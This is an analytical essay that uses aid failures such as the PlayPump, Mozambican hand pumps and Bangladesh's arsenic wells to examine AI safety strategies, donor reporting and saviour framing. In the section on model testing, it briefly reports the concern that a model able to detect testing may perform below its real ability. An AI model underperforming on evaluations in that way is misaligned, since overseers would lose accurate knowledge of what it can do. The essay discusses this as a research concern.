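# What failed aid projects suggest about the strategies of AI safety organizations

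## Theories of change, AI safety strategies and what counts as a backfire

AI safety organizations are groups whose stated aim is to reduce serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They include nonprofits, funders, campaigns and the safety teams inside frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Most are young, and the disaster they most want to prevent has not happened, so nobody can check their record against it. Development aid has a much longer record, because governments and charities have paid for wells, clinics and schools for decades, in places where their own staff do not live. Some of that work succeeded, some did nothing and some did harm. In a number of cases, researchers later traced step by step what went wrong. Planners lacked knowledge that local people had, cast themselves as rescuers, or never learned what their work did. To ask whether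 AI safety groups run the same risks, one has to examine each strategy separately, using a common vocabulary for how a project is supposed to work.

### A water project as a chain of causes

In aid work, a project's theory of change is a stated chain of causes from an organization's activities to the result it wants, with the assumptions at each step. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), a reference work for aid agencies, includes both implicit and explicit assumptions in the theory.

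In a simple example, a donor pays for a hand pump, families use it, and their children fall ill less often. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government aid agency, funded such a project in northern Mozambique under an agreement that ran from 2008 to 2013. The $12.9 million plan covered 615 boreholes with hand pumps, committees to maintain them, and hygiene training for 8,400 people. MCC expected the project to reduce waterborne illness and the time people spent fetching water and nursing the sick, leaving them more time for productive work.

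| Link in the chain | What has to be true | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Money to pump | Builders reach clean water, and villagers can keep the pump running | Water at the pumps tested at low risk, but only 6 percent of water committees expected their pump to work in ten years |
| Pump to use | Families live close enough and can pay | Use of safer water rose by 16.7 litres per person a day, but past 1.2 km a household was more likely to skip the pump than to use it |
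| Use to clean drinking water | Water stays clean between the pump and the cup | Almost half the samples of pump water stored at home showed high-risk contamination |
| Clean drinking water to health | Germs have no other easy way in | Training changed neither handwashing nor sanitation, and reported waterborne illness in children under five did not fall |

The causal chain failed in the home, where stored water did not stay clean. In *Understand the program logic*, a short note on lessons from the project, MCC concedes that it had assumed the water would stay clean and that storage should have been "a key factor considered in program design". Earlier research on water and disease had already suggested that storage mattered. The pumps still helped. Water collectors reported saving 55 minutes on every 20 litres, and fewer households said that fetching water kept a child from school. People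 spent the time they saved on chores, rest and family as well as farm work, and household income did not change. The project failed as a way to reduce diarrhoea, but a woman who used to queue at the well might not call it a failure.

An output is what a project produces, such as the pumps and training sessions in the Mozambique example. An outcome is the change that follows, such as families drawing water from the pumps. Impact is the final effect on people's lives. Outputs are within the project team's control, as the OECD notes, while outcomes and impact depend on what other people do. For an AI policy group, the output might be a brief, the outcome a law, and the impact a lower risk of disaster. Monitoring means tracking whether the planned steps happened. On its own, it would have made the Mozambique project look like a success, because the pumps were installed. Evaluation means judging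 what those steps achieved.

Evaluating an intervention requires a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. The final study, *Impact Evaluation of the Mozambique Rural Water Supply Activity* (2014), from Stanford University and Virginia Tech, surveyed households in 2011 and 2013 and compared the change in 15 communities that got pumps with the change in 23 that did not. Incomes were rising across the whole region, so a before-and-after comparison would have credited the pumps with money that people were going to earn anyway. A randomized trial assigns the intervention by chance, so later differences between groups can only come from the intervention or from luck. In Mozambique, the districts and communities had chosen where the pumps went, which leaves more room for doubt.

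Long chains are hard to evaluate. MCC's *Intermediate indicators should be included in evaluations* draws this lesson from a water project where diarrhoea did not change but the chlorine left in the water, a sign that treatment was working, did improve. It recommends measuring the middle links. AI safety groups need that advice even more, because the last link in their chain is the absence of a catastrophe, which they cannot count.

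### No effect and backfire

A backfire is an intervention that makes the problem it targeted worse, or leaves the people it was meant to help worse off than they would have been without it. The Mozambican pumps had no measurable effect on illness, so they count as a failure but not a backfire.

*Failure in international aid* (2009), from the nonprofit charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguishes projects that achieve little from projects that do harm, and gives examples of both. A Kenyan school curriculum on HIV barely changed knowledge or behaviour. An iron supplement programme raised hospital admissions and deaths among children, apparently because iron made them more vulnerable to malaria. Researchers discovered this in a formal study, and international guidelines changed as a result.

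Whether an evaluator sees a failure, and which kind, sometimes depends on when they measure. The DrumNet programme in Kenya succeeded in moving farmers from local crops to export crops. A year after the evaluation ended, the exporter stopped buying because of European regulations. Farmers sold their crops cheaply to middlemen or not at all, and defaulted on their loans.

The most discussed candidate for a backfire in AI safety is the capabilities side effect, in which safety work makes AI systems more powerful or more marketable and so speeds up their development. To show that this has happened, one has to argue that without a given safety technique a product would have come later or sold worse. Evidence that the technique helped sell the product is not enough, and there is no comparison group like the villages that go without the project in an aid trial.

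### The main strategies of AI safety

Technical researchers look for ways to make AI systems behave as intended, and to notice when they do not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It covers assessing risk, building reliable systems, controlling systems once they are running and, under a separate heading new this year, strengthening society's ability to withstand failures and misuse. In this theory of change, researchers develop a method, developers adopt it, and their systems become safer. Adoption is the doubtful step. According to the same document, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and better ones will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them.

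Many safety researchers take jobs at frontier developers, where they can study the strongest models and argue with the people who decide on releases. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, credits them with securing large amounts of computing power for alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act on human aims and values. Critics worry about "safetywashing", in which a company shows off its safety work while continuing to build ever more powerful models. The strategy rests on the belief that researchers influence the company more than it influences them.

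Companies can also make safety commitments. Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer tests its models as they grow, halts development if the tests reveal dangerous abilities, and otherwise continues. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pioneered these policies with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Government summits at Bletchley Park in Britain and in Seoul produced further commitments. All of these commitments depend on companies keeping them when doing so becomes expensive. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts by a co-author of the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, argues that they are unlikely to hold.

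Laws can bind companies that would rather not make voluntary commitments. Advocates have mostly pursued laws through what they call the inside game, in which experts talk to ministers and take jobs in government. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, the researcher and writer Anton Leicht traces Britain's AI safety institute and the first summit to repeated meetings between safety advocates and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 included testing and transparency rules that safety advocates had championed. But friendly leaders leave office, and their successors can undo their policies, as the Trump administration did when it rescinded President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Campaign groups such as PauseAI therefore appeal to the public with protests and lobbying, and a few activists have gone on hunger strike outside company offices. Their approach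 depends on turning public worry into political pressure without making AI a partisan issue.

In AI, "evaluation" usually means testing a model, not assessing a project as it does in aid. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute both run such tests. The institute hired technical staff from leading developers and became the template for similar bodies elsewhere. A test is supposed to reveal a dangerous ability in time for a company or a government to act. It can fail because nobody acts or because the result is misleading. Casper and Mindermann warn that a model that can detect it is being tested may perform below its actual ability.

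Training programmes supply the people for this work. The best known, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS have risen roughly twentyfold in three years. That figure measures demand for places, not whether the programme changed what graduates went on to do or whether that change lowered any risk.

### The plan of 2024

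Part 1 of *Have we already lost?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in April 2026, describes how these strategies were meant to fit together in a three-stage plan as of mid-2024.

The first stage was to buy time. Responsible scaling policies and agreed red lines would slow development once it became truly dangerous. A less attractive alternative was for one developer to get so far ahead that it could use months of its lead for safety work. Model testing served this stage because alarming results would build political will, and because a promise to stop at certain test results means nothing unless someone runs the tests. Advocates therefore steered talented people into testing.

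Next, developers would build AI powerful enough to do useful research, but not too powerful, and safety researchers would find ways to align it or at least control it. The techniques could be improvised and had to work only on models able to double or triple research productivity. They might well fail on stronger ones. Meanwhile, researchers would map out work that humans could not yet do, such as mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network), so that AI could take it on later.

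In the last stage, people would use the machine labour to develop technical and policy solutions for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. This stage got the least thought, and many hoped, in the author's words, to "wing it".

The post also lists the assumptions. Nobody could halt AI development in the near term, but there might be enough political will for conditional pauses. Humans lacked the time or ability to solve alignment without help from AI. Relatively weak AI would do useful work even if methods of controlling it were imperfect, and researchers could state the problems clearly enough for it to make progress on them. Anthropic was expected to play a large part, as a place to do research, a pioneer of voluntary commitments and a way to have a say in decisions about AI.

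This is a full theory of change, and it is more explicit about its assumptions than MCC seems to have been about stored water. Its stages depend closely on each other, so if the expected time is not gained, the rest has to be rushed. The author reports that the community put great effort into each approach, which in aid terms is a report on activities and outputs. On results, Part 3 of *Have we already lost?* concludes that we have not yet lost, partly because improvised methods of control have kept working on more capable models than some people expected.

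This account may be tidier than the reality because it was written in 2026 about 2024. A commenter also objected that it described "the Constellation Plan", named after a research centre in Berkeley, rather than the plan of the whole field. For example, the plan does not include mass campaigning.

### Three questions to put to a project

The failures that recur in aid can be turned into questions that take yes, no or unknown for an answer:

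1. Did somebody know how the setting worked, and did the planners fail to ask them?
2. Did the rescuers' account of the problem set the plan, over the account of the people affected?
3. Did a result that should have changed the plan fail to reach the decision-makers, or reach them too late?

A yes means the failure is present, and it must include who knew, whose account it was, what the result was and when it would have arrived. If the record lacks these details, the answer is unknown.

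The question about knowledge concerns local knowledge, meaning what people in a setting know about how it works. In Mozambique the answer is yes, because any household could have described how it stored water, but the design relied on an assumption instead.

Saviour framing is the habit of presenting outsiders as rescuers and the people affected as passive. It shows up in what aid projects measure. Aspen Digital, a US policy programme, argues that definitions of success in aid tend to reflect the values of funders. Countries met targets for school enrolment, for instance, while more than half of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries could not read a simple text. The evidence of saviour framing in the Mozambique project is mixed. MCC valued the time people saved at what they could earn in it, although they chose to spend it in other ways, but communities helped decide where the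 pumps went. It is unknown who first decided that illness and lost working hours were the problem.

Feedback is information about results that reaches decision-makers in time and with enough force to change what they do. The follow-up survey in Mozambique took place in 2013, the year the funding agreement ended, so the poor results came too late to change the work on those 615 pumps. They did reach MCC, which now requires peer review of the assumptions behind projects that combine water and health. Feedback depends heavily on whom an organization must answer to. Upward accountability is to funders and downward accountability is to the people affected, and a project can satisfy its funders for years without being accountable to the people it affects.

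### Who is local in AI

An aid worker who flies from Washington to a Mozambican village is an outsider there, whereas many people who work in AI safety are insiders. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier developers. Transformer, whose main funder also pays for much of the field, describes funders, nonprofits and company staff who share offices, friends and a few neighbourhoods in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. These people know very well how a developer works, but they lack distance, and a closed group can mistake its shared opinions for facts.

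The same person can be an insider at a company and an outsider in a legislature, a group of users or a language community, so "local" has to refer to a specific setting. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht criticizes safety advocates for celebrating a call for AI "red lines" at the United Nations that, as far as he can tell, most of the powerful decision-makers on AI have never heard of. Language can also make people outsiders. Aspen Digital points out that the standard tests that guide AI development are mostly in English, and that people in poorer countries seldom have a say in what those tests measure.

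### What famous failures can show

Well-known aid disasters are a selected sample. They are known because something went badly wrong and somebody investigated, which is rare. GiveWell found that most project evaluations came from the agencies that ran the projects and checked only immediate objectives, such as whether a well was built, so the effects of most programmes were unknown. Successes and failures that drew little attention are missing from the record. A few notorious cases can therefore show how good intentions lead to harm, including which link in the theory of change failed and which warnings went unheeded, but not how often this happens in aid or in AI safety.

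## PlayPumps in southern Africa, and how AI safety groups report to donors

The PlayPump, one of the best-known failures in aid, is a playground roundabout that pumps water as children spin it. In the mid-2000s American donors backed a plan to install 4,000 of them in ten African countries, but the campaign had quietly stopped by the end of 2009. Donors heard how many pumps had been installed long before they heard whether the pumps worked. Some AI safety grants show a similar gap between reporting what was produced and learning whether it works.

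### How the pump worked and who paid for it

A mechanism under the roundabout turned its spinning into the up-and-down stroke of an ordinary hand pump, which lifted water from a borehole to a 2,500-litre tank seven metres above the ground. Villagers drew the water free from a tap. The four sides of the tank were billboards. Advertisers would rent two of them, which would pay for repairs, and the other two would carry messages about health and education. According to UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump® Water System as an Appropriate Technology* (2007), Roundabout Outdoor, the South African advertising company that developed the system, guaranteed each pump for ten years and hired repair teams to look after about 100 pumps each.

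The PlayPump appealed to donors because one payment bought water, a playground and public health messages, and left a poor village with no running costs. It also looked good on camera. Nelson Mandela visited a school with a new PlayPump in 1999, and a World Bank award the next year paid for 40 more, according to Stanford Biodesign, a health technology programme at Stanford University.

Large-scale funding came after a television report. Amy Costello, a reporter for the American public television series FRONTLINE/World, had spent years covering bad news in Africa and was glad to find a hopeful story. Her 2005 film followed Trevor Field, a former advertising man who had become the PlayPump's chief salesman. In September 2006 Laura Bush, then First Lady, announced $16.4 million for the pumps. The US government pledged about $10 million of this, according to Costello's 2010 follow-up, FRONTLINE/World's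 *Southern Africa*. Another $5 million came from the foundation of Steve Case, who founded America Online, and his wife Jean. Jean Case told Costello that she showed the 2005 film to potential funders before anything else. PlayPumps International, the nonprofit that ran the campaign, hoped to raise more than $60 million by 2010.

### What the evaluators found

UNICEF studied the pumps in August and September 2007, when more than 900 were in place, over 90% of them in South Africa. Its researchers interviewed the makers in Johannesburg, inspected pumps in South Africa, Mozambique and Zambia, and talked to users, officials and aid workers. UNICEF was not neutral, since it had helped introduce the pump in Mozambique and had paid part of the cost of at least one in Zambia. The study had no comparison group. For Zambia, UNICEF gives percentages without the number of sites, but each percentage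 is close to a multiple of one eighth, which would fit a sample of only eight pumps.

PlayPumps broke down less often than the usual hand pumps, and the distance between tap and borehole made contamination unlikely. But they pumped slowly. The makers advertised up to 1,400 litres an hour, while people in Mozambique reported that filling the 2,500-litre tank took about four hours of continuous pumping, or about 625 litres an hour. Children tired quickly because every turn needed an extra push to start the piston's upstroke. Some fell off onto the concrete base, and one broke an arm.

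When no children were around, women had to turn the roundabout themselves. Some in South Africa and Mozambique did not mind, though those near a public road in Mozambique felt embarrassed when passers-by did not realize it was a pump. All the women interviewed in Zambia disliked turning it, and at one site there, adults paid children to play on it.

Many PlayPumps replaced hand pumps that people already had. At 63 percent of the Zambian sites, users said nobody had consulted them properly or offered them a choice, and they preferred the old pump. The advertising income was also doubtful. Three quarters of the Zambian tanks carried no advertisements, and the company would not reveal how much the others earned. It pooled the revenue, and income from pumps beside busy roads was meant to pay for repairs in remote villages, where few advertisers wanted a billboard. About 60 percent of the communities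 visited in Mozambique reported prompt repairs. In Zambia, a quarter of the pumps needed some repair, most users did not know whom to call, and one school had waited five months for a tap to be fixed.

By then each pump cost about $14,000, up from $6,500 two years earlier. People in the water sector told UNICEF that the same money would buy several boreholes with hand pumps. That estimate may be too optimistic, since MCC's project in northern Mozambique planned to spend about $21,000 per hand pump, including training. Hand pumps also break, and MCC's *Increasing Access to Safer Water in Rural Mozambique* (2014) records the committees' worries about money, spare parts and skills for repairs. But PlayPumps usually went onto existing boreholes, so the real alternative was often to fix the pump already there.

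UNICEF advised its partners to install PlayPumps only at schools and similar institutions, to leave existing hand pumps alone unless users asked for a change, and to treat the system as a pilot everywhere outside South Africa.

A second evaluation covered Mozambique, which had about 100 pumps in schools and communities in Maputo and Gaza provinces. In *Evaluation of the PlayPumps installed in Mozambique*, Erpf and Obiols (2008) studied the pump's technical performance, acceptance by users and costs for the Skat Foundation, a Swiss organization that works on rural water supply. Their first concern was the energy the pump required, because children had to lift water from the borehole to the top of a tower and needed extra force to start the heavy wheel. They also criticized how the partners had carried out the project. This is very probably the study that FRONTLINE/World describes as an unreleased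 report for the Mozambican government. According to FRONTLINE/World, that report found pumps out of order for up to 17 months, children who did not play as expected, and maintenance that was "a real disaster".

### The claim about 27 hours of play

In a 2009 Guardian article, Andrew Chambers calculated that children would have to play on PlayPumps for 27 hours a day to meet the campaign's target. This is the most repeated figure about the pumps.

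Most of the figures in this calculation came from PlayPumps International. It promised water for up to 10 million people from 4,000 pumps, or 2,500 people per pump. If each person needs 15 litres a day, a common minimum in emergency relief, each pump must supply 37,500 litres a day. At the advertised rate of 1,400 litres an hour, that takes 26.8 hours. This rate assumed that children would keep up 16 turns a minute, with water 40 metres down. At the speed people reported in Mozambique, delivering the same amount would take 60 hours.

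| | At 1,400 litres an hour | At 625 litres an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time to give 2,500 people 15 litres each | 26.8 hours | 60 hours |
| People who get 15 litres from two hours of play | 187 | 83 |
| Time to give 500 pupils 2 litres each | 43 minutes | 96 minutes |

The calculation refutes the campaign's promise, which anybody with the brochure could have checked in 2006. The pump could still have been useful. Field told Costello that he aimed to give children enough water to get through the day, which is plausible at a large school, as the last row shows. He conceded that the pump worked mainly at large schools.

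### The reporter's return

After the funding announcement, Costello went with Field to Intaka primary school in Mozambique and watched a PlayPump being installed. He seemed confident, and the children seemed to be having fun. Three years later she found the roundabout still there, but the tank was empty and the children were standing idle. A visitor on installation day can see that children enjoy a roundabout, but can hardly tell whether they will still be pushing it after a year, or whether anybody will come to fix it when it breaks.

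At a more remote site, women told Costello that the old hand pumps had been much easier to use and that nobody had asked them about the change. One said the PlayPump had produced no water for six months. They had called and texted the repair line but got no answer. Save the Children, which had installed dozens of pumps with Field, told Costello that all of them had worked in December 2007 and that only 13 still did. It had received complaints "pretty much right after installation".

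Each partner blamed someone else. Field said he had warned Save the Children about its choice of sites and had gone back three or four times to attempt repairs. The unreleased government report partly supports him, because it found that Save the Children had not properly tested sites and water quality. Field and Save the Children both asked PlayPumps International to pay for replacing the failed pumps, but it refused. PlayPumps International kept raising money towards its goal of 4,000 pumps even while UNICEF's evaluation was circulating among major funders. A former communications manager, who had visited more than 100 sites, described pressure to install as many pumps as possible.

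The bad news therefore reached people who could act on it, but it wasn't enough to change a plan that measured success by the number of pumps installed. The funders' own account was short. In a letter posted on the campaign's website at about the time Costello's team began asking questions, they admitted "long-standing challenges" and called the campaign "hard and humbling work". PlayPumps International's *An Update from PPI* (2009), addressed to small donors on a giving website, opened with thanks and "exciting new developments", and described better access to water for hundreds of communities and schools. The organization gave its unused pumps to another charity, Water For People, which planned to install them only in limited circumstances.

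The PlayPump left people in some villages worse off than if no donor had come. They lost a working hand pump and then went months with a dry tank, though they eventually got their hand pumps back. The record is better elsewhere, and Roundabout Water Solutions, the South African organization behind the pump, was still installing its systems in 2018, as its *2018 report* (2019) shows.

### What AI safety donors hear back

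Much of the money given to AI safety buys research, briefings and meetings with officials. Donors cannot check the results as easily as they could check whether a PlayPump's tank was dry, so they depend heavily on what grantees choose to report.

In August 2026, an adviser to wealthy donors described a grantee that had reported its project as a success because it had made 20 policy recommendations. When pressed, the grantee said that only four had been adopted, even in part. The adviser acknowledges that this may be a good result, but the donor had to ask to find out. He does not name the group or its field, though he thinks this kind of reporting is particularly common in AI governance, the part of AI safety that works on laws and institutions. He also recalls an organization that places people in government and reported that one of them had written a memo on an AI safety decision for the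 National Security Council. About a week before the report, the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite.

These are anecdotes, and they come from somebody who sells help with monitoring. Future Matters, a Berlin think tank, found that 13 of 22 major donors could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. All of them were "earning to give", which means working in a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Four of the six who worked at frontier developers were among the 13, so being close to the technology did not help much. The finding suggests that many people are paying for results they cannot see, though a donor's uncertainty does not show that the work fails. The sample is also small, and Future Matters has a stake in the diagnosis. On Think Tanks' *Future Matters* notes that the think tank provides strategy and communications services to nonprofits in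 the field.

There are good reasons for this. Several groups usually push for the same law, the effects may take years to appear, and an organization that boasts about persuading a minister may not get another meeting. Future Matters attributes the problem to how hard the work is to observe. The adviser is less forgiving. He argues that it is difficult to prove a group caused a law but routine to track whether it did what it planned, and that a donor can look for the group's wording in a bill or telephone legislators' staff. He favours agreeing on targets in advance, with a probability for each. Donors often model what a grant might achieve before they pay, then never check afterwards. Even GiveWell began systematic reviews of its past grants only in 2025, and found that some had done much better than its models predicted and others worse.

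The sums involved are growing. TNW, a technology news site, reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Paying out a tenth each year would provide $37 billion for all causes. But a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, guessed in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated AI safety grants full time. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and said he had low confidence in it. If it is roughly right, each of them already directs millions of dollars a year, which leaves little time to check what past grants achieved.

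### Grantmakers without a scoring sheet

The sharpest public complaint about these funders comes from the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group that suspended its work in 2025 after they declined to fund it. He had an obvious interest in the matter, but he had also spent five years helping to run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties. Federal law required written scoring rules for those competitions, and everybody could see who had won and why.

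He looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five major funders and found none who had made grants at a traditional foundation. He then published the rejections he had received. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, wrote that his group did not clear an "especially high bar" and expressed doubts about its "political aptitudes", without defining the bar or explaining how it had judged aptitude. It publishes general criteria, such as track record and cost-effectiveness, but weighs them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, scores applications from −5 to +5 and in one period required an average of 2.9, but gives its assessors no common list of scoring criteria.

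Funders have answered some of this. One grantmaker feared that rewarding advocates for meetings with Congress would lead them to hold pointless meetings. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that estimating cost-effectiveness correctly was so difficult that funders mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement. Another doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, but the homelessness competitions are a counterexample. The former Coefficient grantmaker points to good early grants, including $250,000 in 2019 for the student project that became MATS. He adds that many of the best successes are too sensitive to describe, and admits that this amounts to asking for trust.

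Secrecy may well be necessary in some of these cases, but it means an outsider cannot tell a confidential success from a failure. Grantees' results are also hard to check. One reader sympathetic to the Center for AI Policy's complaint looked into the group and found its accomplishments hard to verify. What a scoring rule rewards matters as much as whether it is written down. Written rules alone would not have prevented the PlayPump's failure, since it might have scored very well on pumps per year.

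Feedback failed in the two reporting stories, where somebody knew the disappointing result and the success story left it out. Whether the field as a whole has the same problem is unknown. Women at the tap in Mozambique knew within days that a pump had failed, but in AI safety often nobody has collected the equivalent facts, such as who read a briefing and what they did differently.

### Whether AI safety casts itself as the rescuer

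The PlayPump campaign portrayed donors as suppliers of an ingenious machine and African villagers as its recipients. Critics see a similar story in a small group of experts in California and London trying to save humanity from superintelligence.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, uses the word "saviour" for AI as enthusiasts describe it, not for safety groups. But Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, make a closely related charge. They argue that treating superintelligence as inevitable leaves only the question of how to align it with human values, so citizens never get to ask which AI systems they want, who should build them and under what limits. Priorities then follow from a calculation in which even a 1 percent chance of extinction, multiplied by countless future generations, outweighs any harm to people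 alive now. This calculation leaves out rights and dignity because they are hard to quantify. Companies can accept this focus because a distant catastrophe costs them nothing this year.

They also argue that local people see things that a general theory leaves out. During regional elections in Germany, AlgorithmWatch found that AI safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognize or protect regional candidates, whose names a local voter would have known.

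Parts of Loi and colleagues' argument are weaker. As an example of gloomy determinism, they cite an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, but the essay calls for shutting AI development down, which implies that it can be stopped. Worrying about extinction also doesn't require counting future generations, because extinction would kill everyone alive now. Nor does arithmetic rule the field's funders. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund did propose rating projects by the "micro-dooms" they avert, with a 0.01 percent cut in the risk of catastrophe counting as 100, but he later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right. The head of the Center for AI Policy complains that grantmakers use too few numbers, the opposite of AlgorithmWatch's complaint.

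Safety advocates have a more direct answer to the charge of playing rescuer. When they warn the public and lawmakers about a danger, they leave the decision to those people. A legislature can amend a bill, reject it or decide that other harms matter more, whereas the women in Mozambique had their pump replaced without being given a choice. The advocates would also die in the catastrophe they describe, so they are trying to save themselves as well as others.

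This is a good defence of open campaigning, but it works less well for the inside game, which mostly happens in private. Loi and colleagues cite an Open Philanthropy fellowship that placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. They treat the placement as proof of influence, but it shows only access. Like the reports that donors receive, their paper leaves unclear whether the fellow changed anything. Still, voters had no say in which experts the senator heard from.

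It also matters when people are asked. At most of the Zambian sites, the complaint was that users had no choice of technology, and explaining the roundabout to them after the donor had bought it would not have given them one. An AI safety group is in a similar position to the donor if it asks the public to support a finished plan, but not if it lets their answers change the plan. By that test, some of the field's private work uses saviour framing, but its public campaigns mostly don't. It is unknown how often affected people have changed a safety group's priorities.

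## Arsenic in Bangladesh's tubewells, and the side effects of alignment research

From the 1970s, aid agencies and the government of Bangladesh promoted tubewells, narrow pipes sunk into the ground with a hand pump on top, so that families could stop drinking germ-filled water from ponds and rivers. The water from many of the wells turned out to contain arsenic. A second campaign then steered people away from those wells, and there is evidence that more young children died as a result. Each programme reduced the danger it was aimed at but increased another that nobody was measuring. Critics of technical AI safety research say some of it has had a similar side effect by speeding up AI development.

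### Wells that nobody tested for arsenic

Bangladesh is crowded and floods often, and it used to have some of the world's highest death rates from waterborne infections. *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2019) reports that the government, UNICEF, the World Bank and others funded about 8.6 million shallow tubewells between the 1970s and the 1990s. At least 94 percent of rural Bangladeshis switched from surface water to groundwater, which carries far fewer germs.

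Nobody had checked the groundwater for arsenic, which occurs there naturally. Arsenic has no taste or smell, according to State of the Planet (2025), Columbia University's climate news site. Villagers therefore could not have warned the planners, unlike the women at the PlayPumps. Geologists found traces in 1987, and the first documented cases of arsenic disease date from 1994. After a survey in 1998, researchers estimated that 20 million people had been drinking water above the national limit of 50 micrograms per litre. The government later raised the estimate to 30 million.

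The British Geological Survey, which carried out the 1998 survey, had also tested well water in part of Bangladesh in 1992 for a range of substances, but not arsenic. A villager with arsenic poisoning sued its parent body, arguing that the 1992 report had led the authorities to believe the water was safe. In *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, threw out the claim before trial. The judges held that the surveyors had no control over Bangladesh's water supply and were too remote from the people who drank it to owe them a duty of care. Although the surveyors could be liable for what they had done and stated, they were not liable for failing to test for arsenic.

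The ruling settled who was liable, but readers can still take reassurance from a report that omits the most important test. Similarly, if testers check whether an AI model can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, a government may take a good result to mean the model is safe in general.

### The campaign to switch wells

In 1998 the World Bank approved $32.4 million for the emergency, and the following year the government began a national campaign with donors and charities. Testers checked about 5 million wells and painted 1.4 million red, for unsafe, and 3.5 million green, for safe. By 2004 about 80 percent of people knew that arsenic could be dangerous, up from less than 10 percent in the late 1990s. Buchmann and colleagues estimate that around a fifth of the population changed its source of drinking water. If success means getting people to switch, this was one of the most successful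 public health campaigns of its time.

The new sources were often worse in other ways. A shallow well stands in the family's own yard and costs about $200. A deep well, which usually reaches water free of arsenic, costs about $800, so several families have to share one. In Araihazar, a district near the capital, people who moved to a safe well spent fifteen times as long fetching water. They stored it for longer, and dirty hands and cups contaminated it, as happened with the pump water in Mozambique. Other families went back to ponds. In 2004 the government's arsenic policy favored surface water because of an unfounded fear that deep groundwater was contaminated with arsenic too.

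### Did more children die?

Buchmann and colleagues based their comparison on natural variation in arsenic levels, which differ so much over short distances that 88 percent of contaminated wells lie within 100 metres of a clean one. The campaign therefore told some families to give up their wells and left their neighbours alone.

Researchers surveyed 3,160 households in 162 villages in Barisal, a badly contaminated district, in 2007, and two years later tested the shallow well nearest to each home. By then only 1 percent of households were still drinking water with high arsenic, so almost everybody with a bad well had switched. The analysis covered 12,277 children and compared the change in child deaths after 2000 in households near a contaminated well with the change among neighbours near a clean one. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, cancels out any lasting differences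 between the two groups. The study of the Mozambican hand pumps also used it.

| Death before age | Extra deaths per 100 children | Increase over the base rate | 95% range, deaths per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.9 | 48% | −0.5 to 4.3 |
| Two | 2.9 | 63% | 0.2 to 5.6 |
| Five | 5.2 | 46% | 1.4 to 8.9 |

The ranges follow from the standard errors in the paper. The result for infants could be due to chance, but the result for children under five is much harder to attribute to chance, although the true increase could be from about 13 to 80 percent.

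In the simplest version of the calculation, the share of children who died before age five fell by 5.8 percentage points after 2000 in households with clean wells, but by only 1.1 points in households with contaminated ones. Anybody who looked only at families that had switched would have seen a slight improvement and missed the harm, which is visible only when compared with what would have happened if they hadn't switched.

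The comparison assumes that nothing else after 2000 affected the two groups differently. Several checks support this. Within villages, the two groups of households differed slightly on one of 20 characteristics and were similar on the rest. Households whose wells had more than 100 micrograms of arsenic fared no worse than those whose wells were just over the limit, which suggests that the advice to switch, rather than the amount of arsenic, made the difference. The most persuasive check compares places with different access to deep wells. Child deaths rose sharply relative to neighbours where there was no deep well within 400 metres, but not measurably where there were several.

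There are also reasons to doubt this result. The researchers inferred in 2009 which families the campaign had told to switch, and a second measure, based partly on what families reported about their wells, matched the first for only 66 percent of households. Nobody had recorded what the children died of. The effect is also surprisingly large. In 2003 another team calculated that abandoning shallow wells would raise a household's risk of diarrhoeal disease by 20 percent. Diarrhoea caused about a quarter of deaths under five, so that would add roughly 5 percent to child deaths, about a ninth of the increase Buchmann and colleagues found. Either the earlier calculation left something out, such as children drinking less when water is far away, or the later estimate is too high. Families in Barisal also switched wells at an unusually high rate, so the result may not hold for the whole country.

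The 2003 calculation appeared while the campaign was still urging people to switch, so somebody had raised the danger in time. The measurement came about a decade after the testers had painted the wells, when Field, Glennerster and Hussam (2011) circulated a first version of their study under the same title. It was still a working paper in 2022, when they renamed it *The Lifesaving Benefits of Convenient Infrastructure*.

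### Deaths among adults

The campaign's main purpose was to protect adults from cancer and other diseases that arsenic causes over decades. Buchmann and colleagues found no sign that it did so. They asked household heads when their parents had died. Before 2000, parents in homes with contaminated wells died at about the same rate as their neighbours, but after 2000 they died at a rate 27 percent higher. The economists conclude that arsenic had little effect on how long people lived and that the less convenient water shortened lives.

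Epidemiologists disagree about how many deaths arsenic causes in Bangladesh. Public health researchers have attributed about 6 percent of all deaths in the country to it. A 2010 study of adults in Araihazar put the share there at about 20 percent, but Buchmann and colleagues object that the clean wells in that area were mostly in richer villages, where people would live longer anyway.

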